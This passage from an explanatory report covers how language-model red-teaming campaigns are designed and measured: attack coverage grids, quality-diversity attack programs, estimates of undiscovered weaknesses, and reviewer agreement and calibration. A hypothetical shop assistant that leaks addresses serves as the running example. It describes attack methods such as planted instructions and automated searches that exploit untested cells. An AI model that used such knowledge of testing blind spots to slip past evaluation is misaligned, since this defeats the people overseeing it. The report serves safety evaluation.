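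The fixed attack still had some use. On Gemini, the two defences with a score of 0%, PIGuard and MELON, also best resisted the search program. A fixed set of attacks gives every version of a system exactly the same inputs, which human attackers never do, and it costs little to rerun. It therefore suits a developer checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

A small adaptive team can refute a claim of robustness that a static set of any size has failed to refute, as Scale's red-teamers did. When such a team finds no attack, the result is less informative, because it depends heavily on who is on the team. Two of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios did worse than the program. A company that had hired only one of those two would have found no working attack in at least nine scenarios where someone else succeeded.

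Adaptive testing can also measure how much a system has improved if there are more people and they are assigned targets. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 red-teamers each attacked ten combinations of system and task, revising their attacks as they went. They succeeded in 36.2% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, 11.7% against a version trained for robustness, and 7.1% when that version also had a monitor checking its output. They made more attempts per task against the protected systems, so the drop wasn't due to less effort. However, the tasks came from the dataset designed for that training, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

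If the shop can afford either 10,000 fixed prompts or a week with two experts, but not both, the experts are the better choice for finding out whether a determined attacker can get a customer's address. The prompts are better for checking that last month's repair still works.

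## How coverage is defined and measured

Neither the 10,000 prompts nor the two experts' tests will include everything that a customer or a criminal might send to the shop assistant. Coverage is the share of a stated space that an exercise tested, so a coverage figure means little without a definition of that space. The space might consist of goals, attack types, languages, groups of users, tools the assistant can call, conversation lengths, or system settings such as the temperature. An exercise can cover one of these completely and another hardly at all. If testers try every harm on their list using only single messages in English, they have covered all the listed harms but only one language and one conversation length.

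### A grid of 400 cells

Suppose the shop's testers list 10 harms, 8 attack types and 5 languages. Each combination is one cell of a grid, such as address leaks obtained through planted instructions in Portuguese. There are 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 cells, so 10,000 attempts average 25 per cell. If all 25 attempts in a cell fail, the usual 95% upper bound on the attack success rate for that cell is 11.3%.

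If all 10,000 attempts fail, the bound on the average success rate across the grid is 0.03%. The average would be below that bound even if one cell had a success rate of 11%, as long as the other 399 had a rate of zero. The shop could truthfully publish the 0.03% figure while an attacker who happened on the weak cell got an address about once in every nine tries.

Real attempts also cluster in some cells. If attackers choose which cells to test, 9,601 of the attempts might fall in one cell and one in each of the others. The organisers could still report "10,000 attempts" and "all cells tested", even though one failed attempt in a cell rules out only success rates above 95%.

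Lowering the bound to 1% in every cell would take 299 clean attempts per cell, or about 120,000 in total. No campaign can cover every combination of dimensions, because each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. Adding three conversation lengths and four sets of tools would multiply the number of cells by twelve, to 4,800, so the original 10,000 attempts would average about two per cell.

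Pooling the cells gives 2,000 of the 10,000 attempts in each language, which is plenty to notice that the assistant is generally weak in Portuguese. The 10,000 attempts are much less likely to reveal a weakness that appears only when an attempt combines Portuguese, planted instructions and an address request.

Dividing attempts equally among cells is also seldom the best use of a budget. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The shop could reasonably put half its attempts into the few cells where a leak would do the most damage, provided it publishes the number of attempts in each cell.

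Some coverage scores are much coarser than this grid. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* measures coverage by counting how many of six threat categories a run activates, so six well-chosen prompts might be enough for a perfect score.

### Whether the prompts belong in their cells

All these calculations assume that the attempts in a cell test what the cell's label describes. In measurement theory, a test has content validity if its items represent the subject it is supposed to measure.

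The earlier comparison of 17 attack methods used 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. It reported that attacks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against the version of the policy probably in force, which banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials targeted at specific demographic groups.

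Only one of the ten prompts clearly asked for something the policy forbade, which was how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Of the other nine, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. One borderline prompt asked whether the model could provide persuasive scripts for phoning constituents. Llama 3 replied with a script that wasn't aimed at any particular group and was so generic that the reviewers hesitated to call it persuasive.

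If the shop built a row of its grid from ten prompts like these, used equally often, a cell of 25 attempts would contain two or three that clearly tested the policy. Three clean attempts give an upper bound of 63%. If the borderline prompts also count, there are 20 valid attempts and the bound is 14%. The bound depends far more on how the seven borderline prompts are classified than on any statistical refinement.

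The audit is somewhat harsh, because the prompts came from several companies' policies and the reviewers applied only OpenAI's. A prompt that OpenAI allowed might have broken another company's rules. But the claimed 80% success rate referred to OpenAI's policy, so the audit used the right standard for that claim.

Reading the prompts is the best check. A high success rate without any attack is an easy-to-measure warning sign. In categories such as adult content, unmodified prompts succeeded as much as 80% to 94% of the time. One of those prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

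The prompts in different rows of a grid may also differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's in another. If the assistant fails more often on refund fraud than on address leaks, the testers may have written refund-fraud requests that were easier to comply with. The comparison is fair if the prompts in both rows are random samples of what real users ask, because the rates then describe how often each failure occurs in use.

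### Assigning people to cells

Organisers who want even coverage can tell each attacker which cell to attack. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried this at Google DeepMind with instructions that a program generated from up to five parameters. Each instruction specified a safety rule to break, how adversarial the attack should be, and a use case such as searching for information. Attackers chose their own topic but had to settle on it before starting. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the program also picked a random demographic group, defined by race, gender or both.

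The exercise produced 8,360 conversations from 227 or 286 red-teamers (the paper gives both numbers). The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the demographic groups. Three groups got fewer attacks than planned because the researchers couldn't recruit enough red-teamers to match them.

A statistical model that included combinations of race and gender explained the failures significantly better than one that treated race and gender separately. The target was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of women of colour, although no single race or gender stood out. An exercise that covered race and gender only separately would have missed this pattern.

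The evidence that STAR covers more ground than looser instructions is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's crowd study, the 2023 DEF CON challenge, and a set of real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. They used software to place similar conversations close together on a two-dimensional map and divide the map into 20 clusters. Judging by eye, they found STAR's coverage about as broad as that of the other three sets, though in their abstract they claim "improved coverage of the risk surface".

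STAR's cluster counts don't show that detailed instructions broaden coverage. The three largest clusters contain 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's study and 43% for DEF CON. STAR's three largest clusters concern gender bias, racism and medicine, which the instructions had specified. The results are therefore good evidence that detailed instructions control which topics people attack.

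Weidinger and colleagues also describe DEF CON's instructions as more open-ended and argue that its conversations clustered in areas that weren't key targets. But many of those conversations were about financial data and mathematics, which match two of the challenge's set goals, so DEF CON participants also seem to have mostly followed the organisers' directions.

The most worrying comparison is with the conversations that users had flagged. Nearly half of these fell into three clusters, about advice and recommendations, image analysis and software, and a model's inability to respond. Those clusters contain less than 1% of the conversations from the three red-team exercises combined:

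| Cluster | Flagged by users (3,165) | Three red-team exercises (11,626) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, recommendations | 954 | 88 |
| Image analysis, software | 426 | 12 |
| Unable to respond | 168 | 2 |

Part of the gap is harmless, because users also flag replies that are just useless. STAR's red-teamers also couldn't upload documents, so they couldn't find some kinds of failure. Still, a team that wanted to cover what goes wrong for ordinary users would have learned very little from any of the three exercises.

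The wording of instructions can also change the results within a cell. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tested this with an attack program. The researchers rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and used each of the 45 resulting texts to generate attacks on five models. For physical harm, the attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time when the text named only the general area and 12.5% when it named a specific harm (making the poison ricin). On GLM-5.2, one of the better-protected targets, the rate fell from 13.9% to 5.3%. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%.

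A finer grid therefore changes which attacks attackers write, as well as how they are sorted. A cell labelled "ricin" may look safe partly because the label leads attackers to write requests that the model easily recognises.

The researchers conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their data support this only indirectly, because they measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many kinds of harm the attacks revealed. They also used no human attackers. About 500 attacks came from each text, but the statistical model has no term for the individual text, so it probably overstates the evidence for the smaller differences.

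### Programs that fill a grid

An attack program that searches only for the most harmful reply can keep returning to one successful family of attacks. Quality-diversity methods counter this by keeping the best attack found so far in every cell, even if that attack is weak. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to MAP-Elites, an older search method that Rainbow Teaming adapted in 2024 for attacks on language models.

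The program starts with an archive that has one cell for each combination of, for example, risk category and attack style. It takes a stored attack, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, and sends the result to the target. If a judge rates the new attack as more effective than the one already in that cell, the program replaces the old attack. A technique found in one cell can therefore spread to others, and a mediocre attack stays in the archive until the program finds a better one of the same kind.

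Later versions changed the attackers and the cells. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that training a single attacker, as methods usually do, limits the range of styles and risks, so it trains a more varied set. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over strategies and encodings rather than exact wordings, so that a defender can tell from a cell's label what kind of attack it contains. *Incremental Speciation* drops the preset grid and lets groups form among prompts with compatible text.

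*T-MAP* (2026) extends the search to agents that use tools, and it grades how far each stored attack got. One competing method reached many cells, but mostly with partial or weak successes. A map that only marked cells as filled or empty would have made that method look much better than it was.

A filled cell in the archive shows that an attack with that combination of features worked at least once. It doesn't give a success rate, because the program keeps the best attack and discards the failures. If a cell is empty, the target may resist that combination, or the program may be bad at finding attacks for it. Only a test of the program against a system known to have the weakness can distinguish the two.

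The grid may also describe the possible attacks poorly. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) used a 5 × 5 grid of edits to attack models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument. It warns that two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and that new families of edits may lie outside the grid. Testers could therefore fill all 25 cells and still miss the most damaging edit because it falls outside the grid.

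### Why distant prompts can share a weakness

Researchers who don't want to define cells in advance often measure diversity from the text itself. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that gives the prompt's position in a space where texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. The diversity score is the average distance between all pairs of prompts.

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) uses a more careful version. It subtracts the position of the nearest unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful prompt, which leaves the change that seems to have made the attack work. It then averages the distances between those changes. This removes some of the variety that comes only from the topic, but the score still depends on text.

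Prompts with very different text can exploit the same weakness. One attacker might ask the shop assistant for a stranger's address in a Portuguese song, and another in the style of an English tax form. If both attacks work because the database never checks who is asking, one repair will stop both. Identical text can also exploit different weaknesses. If one attacker types a sentence into the chat and another hides the same sentence in an uploaded invoice, the distance between the two texts is zero, but the attacks need different repairs.

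Average distance is also a poor measure of spread, because it can be higher for two attacks repeated many times than for 100 different ones. On a line from 0 to 1, 50 copies of one attack at one end and 50 copies of another at the other end have an average distance between pairs of 0.51. For 100 different attacks spaced evenly along the line, the average is only 0.34.

Counting clusters avoids that problem but introduces others. Someone must choose the number of clusters, and in the STAR comparison the software formed them on the flattened map, which had already lost some of the information in the original space. The software also used whole conversations, including the models' replies, and one of the twenty clusters consists largely of refusals. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the models' styles of reply may have affected where the conversations appeared on the map.

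It is usually better to classify confirmed findings by what went wrong. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for attacking agents, sorts its findings in three ways: by consequence (such as stolen credentials), by method of injection, and by where the attacker planted the instructions. One of its measures is the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two findings drawn at random belong to different categories. If p is the share of findings in each category, the index is

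1 − Σp²

If 90 of the shop's 100 findings used planted invoices and the other 10 all used role play, the index is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. If those 10 findings had instead involved ten different methods, the index would be 0.189, so nine additional weaknesses hardly change it. *ASPIRE* acknowledges this insensitivity to rare categories and uses the index to check whether a few easy attacks are taking up most of the search. Estimating how many weaknesses remain undiscovered requires a calculation that concentrates on the rare categories.

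### Estimating what nobody has found yet

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that a campaign's next finding will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of findings. If a campaign has 1,000 findings and 40 types seen only once, the estimated chance is 40 / 1,000, or 4%. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

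Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. If a finding's type doesn't appear among the other 999 findings, that finding would have been a discovery had it come last. Checking every finding this way gives exactly 40 discoveries in 1,000 trials.

The 4% is a chance per finding. If the 1,000 findings took 30,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is 40 / 30,000, or about 0.13%.

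Neither figure gives the number of undiscovered types. A common estimate of that, called Chao1, uses the number of types seen once, f₁, and the number seen twice, f₂. It puts the number of unseen types at approximately

f₁² / (2f₂)

If the campaign found 60 types, of which 40 appeared once and 10 twice, about 80 types remain unseen. The campaign has therefore found fewer than half of the types, even though the next finding is 96% likely to be of a type already found. This is possible because the unseen types are rare, though they may still be serious.

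*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology into software testing. Ecologists use them to estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the insects they trap. Böhme treated a program's inputs as insects and the path each input takes through the code as its species. He demonstrated the idea on a widely used image library with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs.

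After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen below one in a million. The Chao1 estimate put the share of paths found at 78% after 12 hours, a good reason to continue, and at 98% after 24 hours, a good reason to consider stopping.

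The run continued for a week, so the earlier estimates can be checked against later results. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the final estimate is right, the 12-hour estimate was roughly 18% too high.

An earlier estimate would have been wrong in a more dangerous way, because it would have made the search look nearly complete. Shortly before the sixth hour, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000, and then the fuzzer suddenly found many more. A tester who stopped just before that increase would have found little more than half the eventual paths.

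*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also proposes the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance of triggering an error when a run has found none. A plain zero-success bound is better here. After 124.8 million inputs without an error, it is about 2.4 in 100 million, some thirty times lower than the Good–Turing figure, and it doesn't require sorting inputs into types. Good–Turing is more useful once there are findings to sort.

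### From fuzzers to language models

Researchers have applied these estimates to language models, but mainly to what the models know or say. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Good–Turing in a proof about why models invent facts, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems they know. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a small sample of a model's answers to one question to estimate how many different meanings its answers could have.

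In the last of these, the Good–Turing estimate of the total is undefined if every answer in the sample has a different meaning. The same problem arises in a small red-team exercise with 20 findings, all of different types. The estimated chance that the next finding is of a new type is 20 / 20, or 100%, and there is no usable estimate of how many types exist. The testers can conclude only that they have found few of them.

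*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) asked an open-weight model the same question fifteen times and compared several estimators. In its example, 21 meanings remained unseen, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any answer, so five more answers should produce about one new meaning. Chao1-type estimates were far too high as forecasts for those five answers because they estimate the total number of unseen meanings, however long those would take to appear. An organiser deciding whether to pay for another week likewise needs to know how many new types that week would bring, rather than how many exist.

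Nobody seems to have published an application of this calculation to red-team findings, although the only data it requires is a list of findings with a type for each. The attackers, the target and the classification must also stay roughly the same, and all three may change in a red-team campaign.

Böhme's methods assume that the chance of producing each type doesn't change much during the run. His fuzzer learned from its discoveries, but the effect faded as discoveries became rarer. Red-teamers may have a new idea at any time, as the sudden bends in the 2026 competition's success curves suggest. Attack programs that learn can instead settle on a few attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. If an attacker narrows its range of attacks, fewer types appear only once and the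 Good–Turing estimate falls, even though the target is no safer.

Competition rules can also distort the estimate. Böhme excludes testing tools designed to take a new path with every input, because types then never repeat. A contest that paid only for new types of attack would also have no repeats, so the supply of undiscovered types would seem endless. Paying for near-copies makes the estimate too low. If 400 of the 1,000 findings were one person's copies of a single attack, removing the copies would raise the estimate from 4% to about 6.7%. Organisers can reduce this problem by counting each type once per attacker and looking at the types that only one attacker found.

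The estimate also applies only to attacks that these attackers could have produced. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

Developers often repair a system while testing continues, so later rounds test a changed system. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated method that found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% in the original model and 4.3% after repair. The remaining failures seemed different, involving more complex reasoning or more ambiguous requests. A list of failure types from the first round would have been a poor guide to the second, so testers have to restart their count of types after each substantial repair.

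The hardest requirement to meet is a stable set of types. As when comparing two teams' lists, somebody has to decide which findings count as the same. Drawing finer distinctions among the same findings might increase the number of types seen once from 40 to 200 and the estimate to 20%, while drawing broader ones might reduce the number to 5 and the estimate to 0.5%.

Published classifications of language-model errors tend to use broad categories. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) lists one with 17 categories for at least 10,000 failures and another with 15 to 20 for about 300,000. With so few categories, almost none will contain only one failure, so the Good–Turing estimate will be close to zero however much remains undiscovered. The paper notes that these totals don't show how the number of categories grew as failures accumulated, and suggests plotting how many categories appear in repeated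 subsamples of different sizes.

Even with fixed categories, people may sort the same finding differently. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts judged whether two bumblebees in a pair of pictures belonged to the same species, and were right only 60% of the time. It may be no easier to judge whether two leaks from a language model are of the same kind. Organisers who publish an estimate of what remains unseen should have at least two people sort the findings independently and report the estimate from each sorting.

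## How far human reviewers agree, and how they are calibrated

Reviewers have to decide which attempts succeeded before anyone can sort findings into types. Ganguli and colleagues measured how far people agree on this in Anthropic's 2022 crowd study. They drew 1,000 transcripts at random, half from attacks on a model whose only safeguard was a prompt and half from attacks on a model trained on human feedback. Three reviewers read each transcript and rated from 0 to 4 how well the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad". The researchers didn't define harm, which they considered complex and subjective.

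They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which can handle more than two raters. It is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.55 |

Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 0 and 4. The rise from 0.32 to 0.49 therefore suggests that many disagreements were only about how badly the model had behaved.

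The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 suggests that attackers judged their own work differently from the people who read it later. With four raters, three of the six possible pairs include the attacker. If chance agreement was about the same for every pair, kappa between an attacker and a reviewer was about 0.43. Attackers knew what they had been trying to obtain, which could have influenced their ratings. The difference could also reflect recruitment, since most attackers came from Mechanical Turk and all the reviewers came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The reviewers could also discuss examples with each other and with the researchers in a shared chat channel, which may partly explain why they agreed more.

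Even with an agreement score of 0.55, two reviewers would have given opposite verdicts on about one transcript in five if they counted about 35% of attacks as successes, as the attackers did across the whole study.

### Kappa when successes are rare

The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts from the shop assistant. Each flags 40 as leaks, but only 15 transcripts get a flag from both:

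| | Second reviewer: leak | Second reviewer: no leak |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: leak | 15 | 25 |
| First reviewer: no leak | 25 | 935 |

The reviewers agree on 950 transcripts, or 95%. If each had flagged 4% of the transcripts at random, both would have flagged 0.16% of them and both would have passed 92.16%, so they would have agreed on 92.32% by chance. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.35. If the second reviewer had flagged nothing, the two would have agreed on 96% of the transcripts, but kappa would have been zero.

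When both verdicts are common, a much lower percentage agreement can give a higher kappa. Scale AI's *Unraveling the Mysteries of Inter-Rater Reliability* has an example in which two reviewers accept or reject 50 conference papers and agree on 70% of them. The counts in that example produce a kappa of 0.41.

Kappa also depends on how the organisers chose the transcripts. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 95% of real leaks and wrongly flag 5% of failed attempts, and their errors are independent. Their kappa will be 0.81 if half the transcripts contain leaks but 0.40 if 4% do, even though their accuracy is the same.

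*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of how well leading models resist misuse, reports a kappa of 0.80 for two reviewers who independently labelled a fifth of a sample of 600 attempts. The researchers had deliberately balanced apparent successes and failures in 400 of the 600. The same reviewers would probably have a lower kappa on a random sample of attempts against a model that resists nearly all of them, because kappa tends to fall when one label is rare. Organisers should therefore publish the counts for both kinds of agreement and both kinds of disagreement, and explain how they drew the sample.

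### Agreement and accuracy

Neither percentage agreement nor kappa measures whether the reviewers are right. The two reviewers of the shop assistant would each report a leak rate of 4%. If only the 15 transcripts that both flagged are real leaks, the true rate is 1.5%. If every flag is correct, there are 65 leaks plus any that both reviewers missed. If they never flag a harmless transcript and they miss leaks independently of each other, the best estimate of the total is 40 × 40 / 15, or about 107 leaks. So the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to over 10%, even though the reviewers agree on 95% of the transcripts.

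Reviewers can also agree perfectly and be wrong. Suppose the shop's policy forbids disclosing any part of an address, but both reviewers believe that a street name without a house number doesn't count. If 20 of 40 real leaks contain only a street name, both reviewers will decide that those 20 aren't leaks. Their kappa is 1 and their verdicts are correct on 98% of the transcripts, but they report half the true leak rate.

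The same number of errors would matter less if successful attacks were common. If 500 of the 1,000 transcripts contained leaks, missing 20 would lower the reported rate only from 50% to 48%.

### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because the criteria are vague, because they lack expertise, because their values or experience differ, or because somebody was careless. Organisers need to know the cause, since better instructions won't give a layperson a chemist's expertise.

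When criteria are vague, reviewers judge different things. The Hindustan Times column *Human gold standards are built, not given* gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because it is accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Reviewers in the STAR exercise disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes promotes them and whether bull riding is a dangerous activity.

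*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often adopt their success criteria from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge prompts without stating them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy is meaningless without an explicit criterion, because there is no standard for its verdicts to match.

Missing expertise is harder to detect, because reviewers who lack it can still agree with each other. The reviewers for *AI Security Leaderboard* specialised in red teaming but weren't experts in the subjects of the attacks, which included biology, chemistry and explosives. Two such reviewers can agree that an answer is detailed and looks like a recipe without knowing whether the recipe works. Their kappa of 0.80 is good evidence that they applied the same standard, but only an expert could check whether the answers would have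 helped an attacker.

A reviewer's careless errors can show up when they rate the same transcript twice. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator relabelled 124 responses after an interval and gave the same label to 115 of them, or 93%. If the nine changes came from random slips, about 4% of the labels across both rounds were slips. Some may instead have been changes of mind, because the study deliberately included many hard cases, and the annotator may have repeated some labels from memory, which would hide slips. If a reviewer made slips at that rate on the shop's transcripts, about 38 of 960 failed attempts would be wrongly counted as leaks, almost as many as the 40 real ones.

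Reviewers' differences in values can persist after training. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 language-model replies to invented messages about mental-health problems. The messages weren't attacks, but the review was careful. The psychiatrists used a written rubric covering eight qualities, spent 90 minutes practising and comparing their ratings, and didn't know which model had written each reply.

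Even so, agreement was poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the eight qualities.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", or how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first had given 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter one said a reply deserved a high rating only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

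Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training or adjudication wouldn't resolve such disputes, because the experts hold different and defensible views about what an AI should do. They also worry that longer discussions would make experts conform to the group. They are probably right that no rubric can settle what an AI ought to say, but a red team often doesn't need to settle that. If the developer's policy requires a reply to state that it comes from an AI, both psychiatrists can check whether it does, and they would probably agree nearly every time. The value judgement would then be part of the published policy, where readers could object to it, and would no longer depend on which psychiatrist the developer hired.

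The low correlations may also exaggerate the disagreement. Ratings of the same reply differed from their average by only about half a point. The replies may have been fairly similar in quality, which lowers the intraclass correlation much as rare successes lower kappa. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in their figures, replies that might reinforce hallucinations produced slightly more.

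### STAR's matched reviewers

Weidinger and colleagues treated personal experience as a kind of expertise in judging hate speech and stereotypes. Where possible, they had members of the targeted group review the conversation. For example, women judged attacks on women. Medical professionals and fact-checkers reviewed attacks in their own fields.

Members of the attacked group reviewed 62% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, and outsiders reviewed the rest. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 40% or 41% for outsiders (the paper's tables differ slightly). For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference chance could easily explain.

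The figures for the two rules combined are unreliable. The paper's text gives 45% for group members and 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39% for outsiders. Even the tables can't be quite right if they cover the same conversations, because a combined rate can't be lower than the rate for either rule alone. The hate-speech figures are the safest to quote.

If group members and outsiders reviewed comparable conversations, a developer could reduce its reported hate-speech failures by about a fifth simply by hiring outsiders as reviewers. That doesn't prove that the group members were more accurate. They objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to contradict a user's offensive statement. A more detailed rule could settle some of these cases, whoever reviews them. Weidinger and colleagues also tested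 whether people are better at attacking a model with hate speech about their own group, and found no significant difference.

Demographic differences may explain only a small part of the disagreement between individuals. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) analysed DICES, a set of safety ratings with about 123 per item. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.24, and raters' demographics only weakly predicted their ratings. Jafari and colleagues cite the same dataset as evidence that demographics do predict disagreement. Both can be true, because with so many ratings researchers can detect average differences between groups that are too small to predict one person's rating well. A developer with a demographically balanced panel of five should still expect plenty of disagreement.

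### How STAR handled disputes

Two reviewers rated each STAR conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely did not", and explained their ratings. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then rated it too. The researchers kept all three ratings.

If one reviewer chose "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably did not", the case never reached the third person, because the two ratings were only one point apart. But the reviewers disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded, so a campaign that reports an attack success rate should send those cases to arbitration as well.

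Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts, close to the agreement in the 2022 study. Switching to yes-or-no verdicts had raised agreement at Anthropic but slightly lowered it here. One likely reason is that alpha can give partial credit for close ratings, which Fleiss's kappa does not.

Weidinger and colleagues read samples of the arbitrators' explanations and found them thoughtful. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments and often identified the word in the rule, such as "promote", that had caused the dispute, which is useful for rewriting the rule. But the study didn't compare the arbitrators' verdicts with reference labels, so it provides no direct evidence that arbitration made the final verdicts more accurate.

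### A calibration procedure

Organisers of a campaign against the shop assistant could calibrate its reviewers as follows:

1. Write the success criterion before the first attempt. It should cover borderline cases, such as a street name without a house number, an invented address, or an address that the attacker had already typed in.
2. Run a pilot. Several reviewers separately rate about 50 transcripts, including difficult ones, and give a reason for each verdict. Where the reasons conflict, rewrite the criterion and try it on new transcripts.
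3. Prepare reference cases. People with the necessary expertise and authority agree on verdicts for several dozen further transcripts. Reviewers train on some of these, and the organisers hide the rest among the ordinary work.
4. Remove the system's name and version from the transcripts, shuffle them, and assign them to reviewers at random.
5. Have two people rate transcripts independently, without seeing each other's verdict or an automated judge's.
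6. Send disagreements to a third reviewer, and keep the original verdicts.
7. Check for drift by giving reviewers some of their earlier transcripts again, along with the hidden reference cases.

Double rating a random sample works poorly when successful attacks are rare. A random tenth of the 1,000 transcripts would contain only about four of the 40 leaks, too few to measure agreement on leaks. If the shop can't have two people read everything, a second reviewer should read all the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others. The organisers then have to give each transcript in the random sample more weight than each flagged one when they calculate agreement for the whole set.

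Reference cases have a similar limit. A reviewer who recognises all 20 hidden leaks could still miss up to 13.9% of similar leaks, by the same calculation as for 20 clean probes.

Random assignment matters because some reviewers are consistently stricter than others. In the psychiatrists' study, the most lenient rater scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. If the shop gave the old assistant's transcripts to one of these raters and the new assistant's to the other, the assistant's behavior would seem to have changed even if it hadn't.

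### Evidence for the individual steps

Most of the evidence describes what researchers did, without a comparison group that skipped a step. The 90 minutes of training in the psychiatrists' study didn't produce good agreement, but nobody knows how much worse agreement would have been without the training. Kappa was higher in *AI Security Leaderboard* than in the 2022 study, but the difference can't be attributed to calibration because the tasks and the shares of successes differed.

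The rule against showing reviewers an automated verdict has better support. The *Hindustan Times* column describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with or without suggestions from an AI. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels closer to the AI's. The AI then scored better when the researchers tested it against those labels. Asking a campaign's reviewers to confirm an automated judge's verdicts could therefore inflate the judge's measured accuracy.

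The main argument for written criteria is that vague ones cause disputes. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people rate the safety of AI-generated images, participants rated the images as less harmful to themselves than to others, and the size of this gap varied with gender and race. A criterion should therefore specify whose harm the reviewer is to judge.

It also helps if someone other than the attackers writes the criterion. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes its definition of harm from a standard that a working group from several organisations developed for a separate safety benchmark. This makes it harder to adjust the definition to suit the results of the attacks.

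*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI scores attacks that seek help with hacking. Reviewers first grade the request without looking at the reply, because the same request looks more malicious when the reply is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then grade the reply by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code, while someone who gets working code only has to choose a target. The two grades together determine the severity, so the same working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user had named a target. Cybersecurity specialists judge whether what a coding agent has built is dangerous.

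Scale sells this kind of testing, so its November 2026 guidance is a practitioner's advice, not independent evidence. Its reasoning about the order of grading is plausible and would be easy to test. Organisers could have half the reviewers grade the request before reading the reply and half afterwards, then compare the two groups' agreement and their accuracy against reference cases.

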